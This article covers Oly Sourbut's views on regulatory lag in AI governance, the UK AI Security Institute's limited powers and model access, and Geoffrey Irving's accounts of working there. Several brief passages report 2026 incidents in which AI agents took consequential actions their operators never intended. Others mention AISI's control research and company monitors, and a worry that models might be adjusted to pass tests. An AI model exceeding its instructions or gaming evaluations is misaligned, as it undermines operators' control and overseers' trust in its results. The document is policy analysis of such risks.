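Sourbut thinks that governments move too slowly for AI and that AI tools could help them keep up. He discusses government in the 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World* and a few online comments, which concern regulators in general. He does not appear to have published a memoir of working at AISI or an assessment of its performance. MATS lists DSIT, the Foreign Office, the OECD and parliamentarians among those he engages with on AI governance.

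### The regulatory lag dilemma

Sourbut takes the dilemma from two passages in Leveson's book. In one, she writes that government has to step in if companies can't or won't meet their responsibilities for public safety, though she thinks it much better for company management to take responsibility. In the other, she warns that standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind current technology. A government that steps in may therefore be enforcing outdated rules. Sourbut calls this "particularly pernicious" in a field that moves as fast as AI.

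In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, the AI minister reported AISI's finding that the length of cyber task leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026). If that rate continued and a standard took two years to write, models could complete tasks about 28 times as long when it was finished as when drafting began. A general limit on what agents may do might still work after that change, but a list of tests for them to pass probably wouldn't.

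Governments have even less time to act in an emergency. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments normally prepare for.

Slow drafting only partly explains Britain's lag. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) recounts that before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won, but more than two years later the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. At least some of the delay is deliberate, since the business secretary now opposes compulsory testing.

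One partial answer is to start early on the preparations that take longest. In an online comment about AI strategy, Sourbut argued that people should try to foresee which ones these are, and gave monitoring and defences against biological threats as an example.

### How regulators fail

Sourbut uses an AI regulator to illustrate two of the questions he asks about any controller: whether it understands the situation and whether it decides well. The regulator may have too little capacity for the analysis and foresight it needs, which he considers quite common. It may also be subject to lobbying or capture (coming to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee), which can distort both how it interprets evidence and what it decides. A regulator with good information and sufficient powers may also choose not to use them.

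These failures can look the same from the outside. A regulator that allows a company to release a risky model may have had too few staff to study the safety evidence, or its staff may have studied the evidence and deferred to the company. Hiring more analysts would help in the first case but might change nothing in the second.

### AI tools as a remedy

Sourbut suggests building AI-powered tools for foresight and for open-source intelligence, the gathering and analysis of publicly available information. Of his proposals, these address the lag most directly, because they could help a society notice a new danger and respond sooner.

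The essay covers the tools only briefly. Forethought, a research organisation some of whose staff collaborate with the Future of Life Foundation on this subject, gives more concrete examples in *Design sketches* (2026). It imagines a service that would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine, with estimates as good as those of the best human forecasters. A second service would write plausible scenarios showing where different decisions might lead. An official drafting a rule on AI agents could use the first to estimate how soon advances in agents would make it outdated, and the second to explore how companies might react.

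Sourbut also wants tools that improve public debate, help resolve conflicts and make it easier for groups to coordinate. He discussed related ideas, including collective fact-checking and standards for honest AI reasoning, in the January 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)*.

Another proposal is to use AI to trace what AI systems have produced and, perhaps more importantly, done. The need for this became clearer in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported incidents in which agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. According to Narayan, the agents had been working for hours or days with little or no human involvement. Investigators reconstructing such a run by hand could take a long time to learn what went wrong, while similar agents kept working elsewhere.

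Sourbut thinks automated research could produce defences, such as hardware that supports confidential oversight of high-stakes AI systems. But he calls it "double-edged", since automation can also weaken oversight inside AI companies. Much depends on whether developers direct the extra research towards defences early enough for them to be ready when needed.

Forecasting tools must also be reliable. In Sourbut's study with Barkan and Black, AI models overestimated their own success at coding. A regulator would want to check a forecasting tool's record before depending on it, although the study doesn't show that the models would be bad at forecasting world events.

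Such tools would most help a regulator that lacks capacity, because a small team could examine more evidence and consider more possibilities. Regulatory capture is harder to fix, and Sourbut's essay does not discuss whether the tools would reduce it. A regulator that defers to industry can ignore an accurate forecast, and companies could use the same tools to lobby more effectively. If the regulator bought its tools from the companies it oversaw, it would depend on those companies even more. Coordination tools carry a similar risk. Forethought's podcast episode *AI for civilizational sanity* considers whether they are more likely to enable healthy cooperation or collusion.

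The tools could still make capture more difficult. A regulator with its own sources of technical information would be harder to mislead, and what an AI system had done would be harder for officials to overlook if journalists and members of parliament could trace it. Both effects depend on people wanting to know. Sourbut made a similar point in another online comment, describing good collective understanding as something like the product of people's willingness to understand and their ability to. If willingness is close to zero, better tools will achieve very little. He suggested that most of the task may lie in the willingness.

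### AISI's powers and access to models

AISI responds to the lack of capacity by employing people inside government who can test advanced AI and explain the results. When DSIT founded AISI, it did not make the institute responsible for deciding whether models are released, or intend it to declare any system safe. In Sourbut's terms, AISI helps the government with sensing and understanding, but it has no power to stop a company that ignores its findings.

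Even testing the models depends on the companies' consent. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and officials then had to work out what this meant. According to TIME, they asked for the model weights, which would have let them inspect the models more deeply than they could by exchanging text with them. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable intellectual property, and the government dropped the request.

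AISI and the companies also had to agree on privacy, because AISI would test models on the companies' own computers. Some researchers worried that if a company could watch the tests, it might adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. AISI kept classified information out of its questions, for instance by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one.

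By January 2025, this arrangement had let AISI test at least three leading models before their release. But it made officials reluctant to antagonise the companies, whose cooperation they needed. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that this kind of relationship was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

That reluctance could lead to a mild form of the capture Sourbut describes, even if nobody at AISI had anything personal to gain. AISI has some protection against personal conflicts of interest. Hogarth, its chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI researcher Joseph Bloom argues in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform* that many senior staff could work for a leading AI company and have chosen not to, so they have little reason to impress one. He accepts that junior staff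 may feel differently. But AISI still needs access, and The Star reports that companies still do not tell it how they train their top models.

AISI also needs the cooperation of the US government, as became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take early access for granted.

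The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents by companies, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models or halt their deployment. It also found that whistleblowers have too little protection. Sourbut fears that automation could leave fewer whistleblowers, which would make this weakness more serious.

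Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing on 6 December 2026. He argued that a law made by Britain alone could cut the country off from technology developed overseas, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for companies to give independent researchers access to models before release, and compared this to safety checks in aviation and medicine. Reynolds's argument is more an objection to Britain acting alone than to testing itself, and the government says it is seeking an international agreement that would include independent verification. The events of September suggest that relying on goodwill until then can also leave AISI without access.

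The government is also seeking narrower powers. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would then make detailed rules under the Act, known as secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Leaving the detail to secondary legislation could shorten the lag that worries Sourbut, because ministers can usually change such rules faster than Parliament can pass a new Act.

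### Irving's view from inside

Unlike Sourbut, Irving has published first-hand accounts of working at AISI. He led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI as a research director in April 2024, and later became chief scientist. He explained the move in *Why I joined AISI* and looked back on it in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) as he prepared to leave for family reasons. In both pieces he encourages readers to apply for jobs there, so they are not neutral assessments.

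Irving said he joined because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and because too few technical people were helping governments and companies coordinate to reduce the risks. He thought that market forces pushed companies to favour speed over caution and that governments could help them make safer choices together. Two years later, he wrote that both reasons still held.

Sourbut is concerned about the pace of government, whereas Irving was concerned about the pace of safety research. As a remedy, Sourbut emphasises new tools for governments and the public in his essay, while Irving emphasises having more technical experts work close to policy.

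When he left AISI, Irving wrote that its staff had "lots of access to very senior government decision makers". Within days of joining, he was helping to get the technical details right in the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He also saw many cases of technical research informing important policy choices. Much of this work happens in private, so outsiders cannot tell how often ministers followed the advice.

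When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company, which has deeper access to the best models. He now calls that "a bad take", because companies tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies and independent researchers can try others. But he still thinks some work, such as research needing full access to a leading model's internals, is easiest inside a company.

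In his later account, Sourbut also explains why loss of control requires different work from present-day misuse. Developers broadly agree on the threat of people using AI to make biological weapons, for example, and have safeguards against it, so AISI can attack those safeguards and report the weaknesses. Experts disagree, however, about how plausible loss of control is and what form it would take. When AISI began its research on controlling AI systems, no developer had defences for it to test, so its researchers had to simulate some and attack those. This helps explain why AISI needed the kind of risk modelling Sourbut did.

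Irving notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now use monitors designed for this purpose, so AISI has real defences to examine. The agents that exceeded their instructions in the summer of 2026 did not cause a permanent loss of control, but they gave researchers real failures to study as well as simulated ones.
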